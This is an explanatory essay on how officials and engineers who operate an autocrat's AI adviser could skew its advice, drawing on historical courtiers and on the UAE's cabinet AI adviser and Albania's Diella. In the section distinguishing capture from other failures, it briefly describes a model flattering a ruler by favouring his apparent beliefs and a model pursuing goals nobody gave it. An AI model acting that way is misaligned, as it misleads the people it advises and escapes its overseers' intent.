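# Who controls an autocrat's AI adviser: capture by the officials and engineers who operate it

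## What is an AI adviser to an autocrat, and who operates it?

An AI adviser to an autocrat is a system, built around a language model, that the ruler consults on decisions of state. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply; ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. The adviser also includes the data that reach the model, the instructions it runs under, and the officials who pass it questions and deliver its answers. The United Arab Emirates has already announced an advisory seat in its cabinet for an AI system. For an autocrat, whom no election or court can reliably overrule, the attraction starts with the bad advice he tends to get from people.

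### Why autocrats get poor counsel

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the standard account in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998). A dictator can compel praise, but neither force nor money will show him whether people mean it. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, dinner guests begged him to sing, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The dictator's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn what his subjects and subordinates really think.

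In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024), Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a small model. A popular ruler always sees public support, while an unpopular one sees it with probability q, which rises towards 1 as the regime gets more repressive, because people hide their opinions. If the ruler initially believes he is popular with probability p, seeing a crowd cheer should change that probability to p / (p + (1 − p)q). If he starts at 40% in a mild regime, where q is 10%, the cheers raise his confidence to about 87%. In a harsh regime, where q is 90%, they raise it only to about 43%, so he learns almost nothing. In December 1989, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting applause from a crowd that his party had assembled. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

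Gehlbach and his co-authors doubt one part of Wintrobe's conclusion, that a more repressive ruler must be less secure. A repressive state can also put down challenges easily, so a ruler who doesn't know how much opposition he faces can call out the security forces whether he needs them or not, and survive. Force works against crowds, but it doesn't help a ruler decide how much grain to export, because for that he needs accurate figures.

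An autocrat depends for information on subordinates who know more than he does, and he has reasons to choose less competent ones. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) explains that a competent minister is better at spotting a real threat but also more likely to side with the ruler's enemies when the ruler is weak, so a nervous autocrat appoints loyal but mediocre ministers. A free press would inform him, but also his citizens. Secret services inform only him, but relying on them in effect means sharing power with them.

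Officials also distort their reports because they are afraid to bring bad news. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to industrialise China quickly, local officials competed to report miraculous harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) found that all twenty-two provinces it examined overstated their grain output that year, by between 13% in Jilin and 308% in Shandong. Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the campaign and the false reports, and other officials learned that criticism was dangerous. In 1959 grain output fell by 15% and people were already starving, yet China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

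Researchers still dispute how much of the famine came from false reporting. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, blame a procurement policy that could not adjust to the year's actual harvest. Fan and colleagues answer that procurement had adjusted well enough after the floods of 1954 and 1956, when the government knew about the losses. Their evidence is indirect, since nobody has a record of what Mao knew and when. They infer it from what each level of government did. Provincial officials were selling grain back to hungry peasants by 1959, while the central government sent no systematic relief until 1961. Their draft is preliminary, but the two-year gap is hard to explain if both levels had the same information.

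More recent cases are harder to verify. In March 2022 the White House said that Vladimir Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the invasion of Ukraine was going, as Madhani and Merchant (2022) reported in *Putin’s ‘yes men’ advisers are lying to him about the invasion*. The official who briefed them gave no underlying evidence. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the claims, and The Moscow Times (2022) noted that nobody could confirm them independently.

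### The hope placed in a machine

A language model has no career, no family and no faction, and nobody can frighten it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, described machine learning as looking like an answer to autocrats' prayers, because it promises to tell them whether their subjects like what they are doing. (The essay went on to argue that the technology may feed a regime's fantasies instead.)

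Other writers have treated the machine's immunity to fear as a problem for dictators. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that an authoritarian state cannot threaten an AI into confession or compliance, even with its harshest techniques, and that a machine's loyalty is only ever simulated. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Philosophy Now's review of the historian's book on information, puts the first point more briefly: "You can’t send an AI to the gulag." For a ruler who wants honest counsel, this immunity is partly an advantage, because an adviser with nothing to lose has no motive to soften bad news such as poor harvest figures.

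An autocrat's AI adviser can be weakened by the data it learns from. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that calls this problem the "Digital Dictator’s Dilemma". Citizens who fear punishment are careful about what they write, so their writing gives an AI less information to learn from. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, the AI became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased, and more data did not easily fix this. That system sorted posts for censors rather than giving advice, but the same problem should affect any model that learns from what frightened people write.

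Officials also distort the record. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) says that data in a dictatorship is political capital, so lower officials produce numbers that make them look competent, and that vendors overstate how reliable their systems are. An automated system may make this worse by making bad figures look like hard measurements. The people who run the system also have careers and families, so a ruler or minister can frighten them even though he cannot frighten the model.

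### One question, from the ruler's office to his desk

Suppose a ruler asks his AI adviser whether the harvest is large enough to keep exporting grain. By the time he asks, several people have already influenced the answer.

The first of them work for the company that supplied the model. In pretraining, the company runs an enormous collection of text through the program, adjusting billions of its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. This gives the model grammar, general knowledge and a fair amount of agronomy, along with whatever slant the text had. Few organisations can afford to do this at the highest level, so most governments would buy or download a finished model.

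Engineers then adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples to change how it answers. They might use a few thousand sample questions with approved replies in the style of a state paper. If the approved replies to questions about shortages all open with reassurance, the model learns to open its answers that way too. The change is stored in those billions of numbers, so nobody can read it as they would a memorandum.

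Somebody also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any question and that the user usually never sees. These might look sensible, telling the model to be brief, to avoid speculation and to treat the national statistics office as the authority on harvests. The last instruction has a legitimate purpose, but it could determine the model's answer to the grain question before anyone asks it.

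The model can't know the size of this year's harvest from pretraining, which ended before the crop came in. It depends on figures that pass from villages through counties and provinces to the statistics office, and officials at every level can pad them. China's leaders in 1958 knew about the padding and tried to correct for it. According to Fan and colleagues, Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, told Mao that November that the harvest would be 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put it at 200 million. The state had closed the private grain markets, so there were no rising prices to reveal the shortage, and local officials stage-managed inspection tours.

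A language model might have caught some of the exaggeration. One claim from Guangdong put the rice yield at 60,437 jin per mu, or roughly 450 tonnes per hectare, and a model with any agronomy in its training text could flag that as impossible. But Tan too knew that officials were exaggerating. He could not tell by how much, and a model that receives only the padded returns has the same problem.

The returns reach the model through retrieval. The system searches a chosen collection of documents, pulls out passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the question. Someone decides what goes into the collection. It will include provincial harvest returns but may leave out hospital admissions, railway freight records and letters of complaint, and the answer will not show that they are missing. Accurate figures can also exist on paper and never enter the collection. Fan and colleagues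 report that Xue Muqiao, a former head of China's statistics bureau, advised provincial bureau directors to report whatever figures pleased their provincial leaders, and to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing asked for them later.

The ruler asks his question aloud and a secretary types it, as secretaries and courtiers have done on paper for centuries. The secretary might enter it word for word, or he might type, "How much grain can we export this year while meeting the plan?" With the second wording, he treats the decision to export as settled and leaves the model only to estimate the amount.

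The model returns four pages, including a warning on the third that two county reports of hunger do not fit the provincial totals. The ruler reads one page per topic, so an aide condenses the four pages into a note. The aide leaves out the warning and writes that reserves are sufficient and exports can continue.

Everyone in this chain is an operator: anyone whose work shapes what the AI adviser receives, how it answers or what the ruler sees.

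| Position | What the holder can change | What the ruler would see of it |
|---|---|---|
| Data officials, from village to statistics office | The harvest figures | A national total, with no sign of who padded it |
| Keepers of the retrieval collection | Which documents a search can find, and which come up first | The sources that the answer cites, never the missing ones |
| Model supplier | The text used in pretraining, and with it the model's general knowledge and slant | A product name and a contract |
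| Fine-tuning engineers | Habits of answering: tone, caution, which sources the model favours | A consistent manner, with no trace of the examples behind it |
| Authors of the system prompt | Standing rules on trusted sources, closed subjects and length | Nothing, unless he asks for the text |
| Query writer | The wording of the question, its assumptions and the background supplied with it | His own question, as he remembers asking it |
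| Summariser | Which findings and doubts survive from the full answer | One page; the rest only if he sends for it |

In a small palace office, one person could hold three of these posts. A ruler who types his own questions and reads the full answers does without the last two operators but still relies on the other five. Research on AI in government gives some support for examining the whole chain. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) mapped systems that enable authoritarianism across ten stages of development and deployment, and found the same enabling features, including gaps in oversight, under different kinds of regime. Those features did not depend on the AI being advanced or accurate. The study covers states controlling populations, with little on who controls a ruler's information, but a ruler who inspected only the model would likewise miss problems elsewhere in the chain.

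### Capture, and failures that resemble it

Capture occurs when the operators use their position, without the ruler's knowledge, to make the advice serve their interests instead of his. If the ruler himself orders the system never to mention famine, he gets poor advice, but nobody has captured the system. An engineer who rewrites the system prompt to make the answers clearer has not captured it either, because he is serving the ruler's interest.

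Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a case in which officials misused an automated system. In 2022, after a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling to protest. The officials had access to a system that the public took for a neutral medical one, and they used it for their own purposes. The parallel with an AI adviser is only partial, because a health code doesn't give advice and the immediate victims were the depositors rather than the ruler.

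A ruler may get the wrong answer about grain because of honest error rather than capture. The surveyors may have sampled the wrong fields, or a drought may have arrived after the count. Nobody gains from such an error, and better measurement would fix it.

The model's answer may also have been biased towards what the ruler wanted to hear. Developers commonly fine-tune models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to favour whatever its user seems to believe. A ruler who asks about "our record harvest" signals the answer he would like. This bias can occur even when every operator behaves properly, and the ruler could reduce it by wording his questions neutrally.

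The model could also be pursuing aims of its own that no operator gave it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that, in the longer term, autonomous systems will develop in ways that authoritarian regimes can neither foresee nor punish, though no experiment supports this prediction. A model that drifts towards a goal nobody chose has not been captured, because it has no patron who benefits, as there would be if an engineer had deliberately trained it to favour his own.

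In practice, capture overlaps with flattery and honest error. The Chinese officials who exaggerated their harvests were telling Mao what he wanted to hear, which looks like flattery, and many of them were scared. It still counts as capture, because they were protecting their own positions with figures that wrecked his policy, and he did not know how false the figures were. An operator can also capture an adviser without tampering with anything. If a summariser notices that the surveyors sampled the wrong fields, but says nothing because high exports suit his ministry, he turns an honest error into capture.

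## Does any ruler have such an adviser, and who runs it?

The nearest case is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates under hereditary rulers. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who also rules Dubai, announced an advisory Cabinet seat for a piece of software, the National Artificial Intelligence System. From January 2026 the system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*.

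Sheikh Mohammed tasked the adviser with supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, giving technical advice and making policies more efficient. It was to have no vote on the boards, according to *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025), an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper The National. An adviser without a vote can still have a lot of influence if the voting ministers see no other analysis.

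### What the Emirati adviser does

Officials have published little about what the system has done since January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's web page *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes it in one sentence, as an advisory member of federal, ministerial and government company boards. The sentence is in the present tense, so the appointment seems to have taken effect, but the page gives no example of the system's advice.

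Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, reported three things that are not in Sheikh Mohammed's announcement: that the rollout followed successful trials in the Cabinet, that board members would get conversational advice from the system during meetings, and that the system draws on a map linking federal and local laws to court rulings.

The fullest official description is of a system with a different name, the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of thirty-two specialised AI advisers that the Cabinet launched on 2 September 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each policy, law or programme that comes before the Cabinet. They compare it with practice in other countries and with the UAE's national priorities,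 then present recommendations "drawn from an approved set of inputs and sources". tbreak, a technology site, citing press reports, says the system also connects each new topic to relevant past Cabinet decisions.

An approved list of sources serves a legitimate purpose by keeping rumours and forged documents out of Cabinet papers. It also gives the person who approves it great influence over the advice, and the announcement does not name that person. If the list included the harvest returns but left out hospital admissions, all thirty-two advisers would lack the same information, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

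Sheikh Mohammed said the system would work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions and their implementation. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a way of issuing decisions with the system's support. One system can therefore shape a decision, help issue it and then track its implementation. If it recommended grain exports based on padded harvest figures, and the follow-up drew on the same approved sources, ministers would read that the policy was a success.

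Nobody has publicly explained how the Cabinet AI Advisor relates to the National Artificial Intelligence System. The September announcement does not mention the earlier system, so the new one could be its successor, a part of it or a separate product. Middle East AI News traces both to a 2025 project that used AI to speed up the drafting of laws. That is plausible, but the link is not in the official announcement.

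Maryam Al Hammadi, secretary-general of the UAE Cabinet, told a panel at Davos in January 2026 that AI may inform decisions but people must keep responsibility and authority, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). This is the government's position. It establishes who is responsible for a decision, but a minister can be responsible for one without knowing who chose the evidence behind it.

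Reports of ministers' meetings since the launch do not describe the adviser being used. On 13 October 2026 a ministerial council discussed a proposed law on the country's strategic reserves of essential commodities, a subject close to the question about grain exports. *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, covers several AI projects but reports no advice from an AI system on the reserves or anything else. Two later WAM accounts of the same council, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence & Development reviews national programmes* (2026) and *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026), do not mention the adviser.

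Outsiders cannot tell whether the Cabinet AI Advisor's recommendations have changed any decision, or whether ministers ask for them and then do what they had already planned. Governments rarely publish what advisers tell a cabinet, and the official description of the Cabinet AI Advisor stresses confidentiality, so a lack of public evidence does not mean that ministers ignore it.

### Who builds, feeds and supervises it

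Officials announced both systems without saying who built them. The supervisors are easier to identify because several people hold public posts overseeing government AI as a whole.

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and the president's brother, chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, formerly the Ministerial Development Council. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and laws submitted by federal bodies, makes recommendations to the Cabinet and supervises plans to expand AI across the federal government. The Cabinet AI Advisor is meant for the council's work as well as the Cabinet's, so council members can read the AI's recommendations first and send the Cabinet their own, much like the aide who condensed four pages on grain into one.

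Mohammad Al Gergawi, the UAE's minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the national committee for the government's "agentic AI" project, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human instruction, and the government wants half of its operations to rely on them within two years.

Omar Al Olama, who became the UAE's minister of state for AI in 2017, also chairs its new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. The authority takes over the work of the government's AI office, the telecoms regulator's digital government arm and the UAE Data Office, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*. The magazine expects the authority to speed up AI adoption and develop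 safeguards, including standards for auditing models, testing them for bias and controlling access to data.

Those two duties could conflict. An official whose task is to spread AI through the government has little reason to publicise an audit that finds fault with it. But a ruler who suspects tampering with his data would know whom to summon, which is harder when three agencies can blame one another. Al Gergawi and Al Olama hold the publicly known posts closest to the Cabinet AI Advisor, but the announcements do not establish that either man runs it from day to day.

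On 25 November 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run AI agents, with a single point of access called the National AI Gateway. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes a plan to use at least 90% of agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure. This should make it harder for a foreign supplier to read government papers or change a model from abroad, but it doesn't stop the engineers who maintain the infrastructure at home from doing so.

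Two days later the government presented seventeen partners for the platform. WAM's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة* lists the Emirati AI group G42, its company Inception42, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and Cohere among them. The list does not link any of them to the Cabinet's adviser, and tbreak treats that adviser as separate from the agents that Inception42 and Microsoft offer. If the adviser moved onto FedAI, whoever ran the gateway could decide which models ministers could reach.

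The Inception42 product suggests how far a supplier's access can go. In WAM's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations* (2026), the companies describe a platform that works across all of a customer's existing data sources to build what they call an "AI Brain", with Microsoft's engineers speeding up the installation. An engineer in that position could affect both which documents a model receives and how it answers, powers that two operators held separately in the grain example.

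One supplier also has a link to policymaking. The National (2025) reported that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, sits on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, whose chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, another of the president's brothers. A ruler who wanted a second opinion on a G42 model might therefore end up asking a council that includes G42's chief executive. This overlap is not evidence of wrongdoing, since the same few experts are bound to appear on several committees in a small country.

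The official statements do not name the model, give the text of its system prompt or include the results of any audit. They also do not explain who words the questions, or whether ministers read full answers or summaries. Nine days after the launch, the state news agency WAM quoted Sultan AlRaeesi, an Emirati specialist in AI policy, who praised the initiative but wanted clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability to go with it (*Emirati experts*, 2026).

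The Emirati arrangement also differs from the private adviser a suspicious autocrat might want, because it serves the Cabinet, and the prime minister and his ministers can all consult it. This offers some protection, since a minister who knows the ports can object when the system gives a wrong figure for them. But if Sheikh Mohammed wanted the AI as a check on his ministers, he would be relying on ministers to run the programme around it.

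### Diella and the agency behind it

Albania has an elected government, so its AI "minister", Diella, is not an autocrat's adviser. The case is still useful because prosecutors have investigated the people who ran the system and journalists have been able to report on it.

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. That September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as minister for artificial intelligence and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. In a video for parliament, the avatar claimed to have no personal ambitions or interests, only data, knowledge and algorithms, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*. The claim may well be true of the software, but it doesn't cover the people who run it, and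 Shehu noted that others may write the avatar's script.

Those people work for AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, which created Diella. The agency also manages e-Albania, public databases and the state's IT systems. It therefore held several of the posts that a larger government might divide among rivals.

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspects them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports allegations that members of the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints, so that the companies chosen in advance could keep their contracts.

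One of those complaints came from Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur. In August 2025, according to OCCRP, men with a police siren on their car took him away by force. With them was someone in uniform who posed as a SPAK representative. Meçe said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect the group behind the tender scheme arranged the abduction.

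The allegations remain unproven. Prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which drew on reporting by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. By then the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.

Since the arrests, Karçanaj has left her post, and Igli Tafa, then head of the national cybersecurity authority, was to succeed her, according to Java News' *Mirlinda Karçanaj jep dorëheqjen nga posti i drejtoreshës së AKSHI-t*. Delibashi was released from house arrest on 24 March 2026, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*. By November Karçanaj was required to report to the prosecutors, and Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK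 over tender case* mentions no trial or verdict.

A year after Diella's appointment, prosecutors were still investigating the agency over suspected bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). IntelliNews reported that the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development, and nobody has shown that anyone altered Diella's outputs.

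There may not have been much to alter. In February 2026 Shehu described Diella as still a chatbot, and Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert she interviewed, knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Six months later the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. An operator who wanted to steer contracts would have gained little from a system that helped people apply for documents.

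The worry is what would happen if it did get that power. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked whether its makers could have set it up to let dubious contracts through or give the government unreliable data. He did not claim that they had done so.

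If the prosecutors are right, though, the group would not have needed to tamper with the model. They allege that officials used unlawful tender criteria to help favoured companies, and that others frightened rivals into dropping their appeals. If Diella had been scoring the bids, it would have received criteria that suited one company and a file in which the losing bidder had withdrawn his complaint. Even if it applied the rules correctly, it would have picked the favoured company, and its choice would have made the award look impartial.

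The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. In this example, an auditor who examined only the software would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask why those criteria were chosen and call the company that dropped its appeal.

### Kazakhstan and China

In two other cases, AI has a role in official decisions but does not advise the ruler. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has an AI board member, and Chinese officials have AI tools to support their decisions. A fund's board deals with companies and investments, so an operator who captured its AI member could affect where money goes but would have no direct influence over the head of state.

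AI advice could reach a ruler indirectly, through his officials. If a provincial governor asks a model to assess the harvest and puts the answer in his report, the ruler receives the model's assessment under the governor's name. The ruler can't question the model and may not know that the governor used one. A ruler who refuses to consult AI himself might still depend on the people who operate his subordinates' AI.

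### Who holds the operators' posts, and has anyone captured an adviser?

In both the UAE and Albania, senior officials and the state's technology bodies are closest to the system, and private companies work for them. The public knows much less about the individual posts, especially in the UAE.

| Part of the chain | UAE Cabinet's AI adviser | Albania's Diella |
|---|---|---|
| Data and documents | An approved set of sources, with no approver named | AKSHI, which manages the state's databases |
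| Model and software | No builder named | AKSHI, with a private company for the avatar |
| System prompt and fine-tuning | Not public | Not public, though AKSHI oversees the system |
| Questions and summaries | Ministers work with the system; the role of their aides is not public | Citizens type their own questions on the portal |
| Supervision | Sheikh Mansour's council and Al Olama's authority oversee government AI in general | AKSHI, along with a promise of audits |

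Neither the Emirati statements nor the reporting on AKSHI documents the capture of an autocrat's AI adviser. Convictions in the Albanian case would not change that, since Albania's government is elected and the charges concern tenders. The UAE launched its Cabinet AI Advisor only in September 2026, and there is no published advice to examine.

To prove capture, an investigator would need the model's original answer, the version that reached the ruler, and evidence that whoever changed it was serving his own interests. Comparing the two versions would miss an operator who influenced the answer by choosing the documents the model read, because the versions would be identical. Most of the people who could collect such evidence work inside the government, and some are operators themselves.

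A ruler who discovered that his engineers had been steering him would have good reason to keep quiet, because announcing it would show his rivals that they could do the same. The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence about how often capture happens. The AKSHI investigation became public because Albania has special prosecutors who could act against the head of the agency. An autocrat would probably have to order such an investigation himself, and he would first need a reason to distrust his briefings.

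## How did secretaries and courtiers capture counsel before AI?

Courtiers controlled what rulers knew long before AI, and one of the oldest handbooks for kings, the *Han Feizi*, is largely a warning against them. Its author, Han Fei, was a prince of the small Chinese state of Han in the third century BC. Watson writes in his translation that Han Fei stuttered badly at a time when politics depended on eloquence, and that his king ignored his letters, so he wrote the book.

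### Han Feizi on the blocked ruler

*Han Feizi* lists five ways ministers can block a ruler. They can shut him out, take over the state's wealth, issue orders as they please, do good deeds in their own name, and build cliques. Only shutting him out directly concerns information, but the other four help ministers keep doing it, because a minister with money and a clique can reward people for staying quiet.

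The ruler can't solve this by inspecting everything himself, because the day is too short and, if he relies on his eyes, his subordinates will "prettify what he sees". Han Fei adds that capture can be as gradual as a change in the landscape, so a ruler who once faced west ends up facing east without noticing. With an AI adviser, the equivalent might be a system prompt that gains one reasonable-looking instruction a month.

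Han Fei also worried about people who held no office. In a chapter on the ruler's safeguards, *Han Feizi* warns that if a ruler repeats confidential advice to his attendants, anyone who wants to speak to him will court the attendants first. Another chapter says that a ruler who accepts wise counsel and then discusses it with his attendants is letting fools judge the wise. The aide who condensed four pages on grain into one was in a position like that of these attendants.

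Han Fei's best-known remedy is for the ruler to hide his wishes. If he reveals them, "his ministers will put on the mask that pleases him". *The Two Handles*, a chapter of the *Han Feizi*, calls a visible preference a foothold for ministers who want to take over the ruler's rights. A ruler who hoped to export grain would therefore ask about the harvest without mentioning exports.

The ruler should also compare what each official promised with what the official then did, a method Han Fei called "forms and names". He rewards officials whose deeds match their promises and punishes those whose deeds don't, even if they did more than they promised. He gives each office to one man and stops the officials from talking to one another. *Han Feizi* says the ruler should hold his attendants to their words and not let them add any.

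This works when the ruler can see the result for himself. If a general promises to take a city, the king will find out whether he did. A harvest is harder to check, because the officials who promised it may also be the ones who report it, as in China in 1958. Keeping officials apart wouldn't have helped much that year either, because they were all afraid of the same thing and didn't need to conspire.

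Han Fei's own death shows how easily a minister could cut someone off from a ruler. The king of Qin, who later became China's First Emperor, admired Han Fei's writings and welcomed him as an envoy. But Li Si, a minister and former fellow student of Han Fei, warned the king that Han Fei would always be loyal to the state of Han, and persuaded him to hand Han Fei over for investigation. Li Si then sent poison to the prison. Han Fei could not reach the king to defend himself, and he drank the poison. The king later regretted his decision.

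This account comes from a biography written about a century later, and Watson says nobody can know whether Li Si was protecting the state or simply jealous. If he was protecting the state, he was serving the king's interest and so did not capture the king's counsel, but the king would have had the same information either way.

### Sejanus and the letters to Capri

Han Fei's ideal ruler stays deep inside his palace and avoids familiarity with his subordinates. The Roman emperor Tiberius (reigned AD 14–37) withdrew much further, and his distance from Rome gave the man who handled his letters a great deal of power.

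Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the household troops of the emperor Tiberius. Tacitus, writing some eighty years later in *The Annals*, says Sejanus wanted Tiberius to live somewhere pleasant and far from Rome. Sejanus would then control who saw the emperor, and would also handle most of the letters, because soldiers carried them. Tiberius left the city in AD 26, soon settled on the island of Capri, and never returned to Rome before his death eleven years later.

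Sejanus also influenced the events that were reported to the emperor. On Capri, according to Tacitus, he stirred up the emperor's suspicions of Agrippina, the widow of his popular nephew Germanicus, and of her son Nero (an uncle of the later emperor Nero). Soldiers recorded their messages and visitors. Agents urged the pair to flee to the armies in Germany, which would have looked like treason. In AI adviser terms, Sejanus was both a data official and the keeper of the retrieval collection, so he could create false evidence and make sure it reached the ruler.

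In AD 31 Tiberius turned on him. Most of the book of the *Annals* that covered these events has not survived, and Donne, in *Tacitus*, points out that historians must rely on inferior writers, many of whom lived long afterwards. One of them, Josephus, says that the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia got a warning to Capri by giving a letter to a trusted slave. Tiberius then sent the Senate a series of contradictory letters, some praising Sejanus and his friends and some denouncing them, until his supporters no longer knew where the emperor stood. A last letter, read out while Sejanus sat listening, ended by denouncing him, and he died the same day. (Harari retells the story as a warning about rulers who trust an algorithm.)

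Tacitus was unsure how far Sejanus had controlled Tiberius. He followed most earlier historians in blaming Sejanus for the move to Capri, but he noticed that Tiberius stayed away from Rome for years after Sejanus died, and suspected that the emperor had simply wanted to leave. The story also gives Sejanus's private motives in suspicious detail, even though he would hardly have written such a plan down. His control of the emperor's letters is easier to believe, because it follows from who carried them. But a single letter that reached Tiberius by another route may have been enough to ruin Sejanus.

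### Drafts and red ink in Ming China

Sejanus depended on the emperor's absence, but in Ming China (1368–1644) secretaries and eunuchs could take over part of an emperor's work even when he lived in the same palace, because they wrote his decisions for him.

The dynasty's founder, the Hongwu emperor, abolished the post of chancellor in 1380, after executing the chancellor for treason, and tried to do the work himself. In eight days in 1384 more than 3,000 separate matters reached him, or roughly 400 a day. His successors turned for help to the grand secretaries, scholars who had started out as palace assistants. By the middle of the fifteenth century an ordinary piece of business went through these steps:

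1. An official sent in a memorial, which was a written report or request to the throne, and a registry passed it into the palace.
2. Eunuchs took it to the Grand Secretariat, the grand secretaries' office.
3. A grand secretary wrote a suggested reply on a slip of paper and attached the slip to the memorial.
4. Eunuchs carried both back to the emperor, who could accept the suggestion, change it or reject it.
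5. The emperor wrote a few of the final replies on the memorials himself, in the red ink that marked an imperial decision. Eunuchs in an office called the Directorate of Ceremonial copied out the rest.
6. Supervising officials outside the inner palace, who could send back a reply they thought faulty, passed the document to the ministry concerned.

The grand secretary's advantage came at the third step. Harvard's *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25*, which describes the next dynasty's version of the procedure, says that the staff could attach more than one suggested reply, and that the one the emperor chose became his official answer. An emperor who picks between two slips makes a real choice, but from options somebody else has set. If both slips on a grain memorial assume that exports will continue, he has to think of stopping them on his own, perhaps at the end of a day with 400 items.

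The eunuchs could gain influence at the fifth step, because a ministry that received a reply in red ink could not easily tell whether the emperor had decided the matter or even read it. According to tradition, the founder had wanted eunuchs kept illiterate as well as out of government, but his great-grandson opened a palace school for them in 1426. The emperor who inherited the throne in 1435 was a small child who could hardly write the replies himself, so the eunuchs' part in the work became routine.

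Liu Jin, a eunuch who served the teenage Zhengde emperor, went further. According to the official history of the Ming, he would wait until the emperor was enjoying himself and then bring him papers to deal with. The annoyed emperor waved him away and asked what he employed Liu for. From then on, Liu decided matters himself without reporting them. At first he only had to make reading tedious enough for the emperor to give it up, and didn't need to forge anything. An aide could do much the same today by sending a tired ruler the AI adviser's full forty-page answer late at night.

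The scholars who compiled that history under the next dynasty had reason to portray the eunuchs as usurpers, because scholar-officials had competed with eunuchs for the same power. Some modern historians see the eunuchs as the emperors' check on the grand secretaries, since officials' drafts had to pass through the palace to become orders. Liu's fall in 1510 fits that view. Another eunuch, Zhang Yong, went to the emperor and accused Liu of plotting a revolt, and the emperor had Liu executed. Liu's power had depended on the emperor's favour throughout, although for about four years ministries had been acting on decisions that the emperor may never have seen.

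### The Qing emperors' private channel

The Qing dynasty, which took Beijing in 1644, kept the draft slips for routine business, but its emperors also created a system of palace memorials that bypassed them. The National Palace Museum in Taiwan says the system began under the Kangxi emperor, grew under his son Yongzheng and was firmly established under his grandson Qianlong. By the early eighteenth century, according to Harvard's *Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17* (2021), it was a secret channel between the throne and senior officials for personal or sensitive matters.

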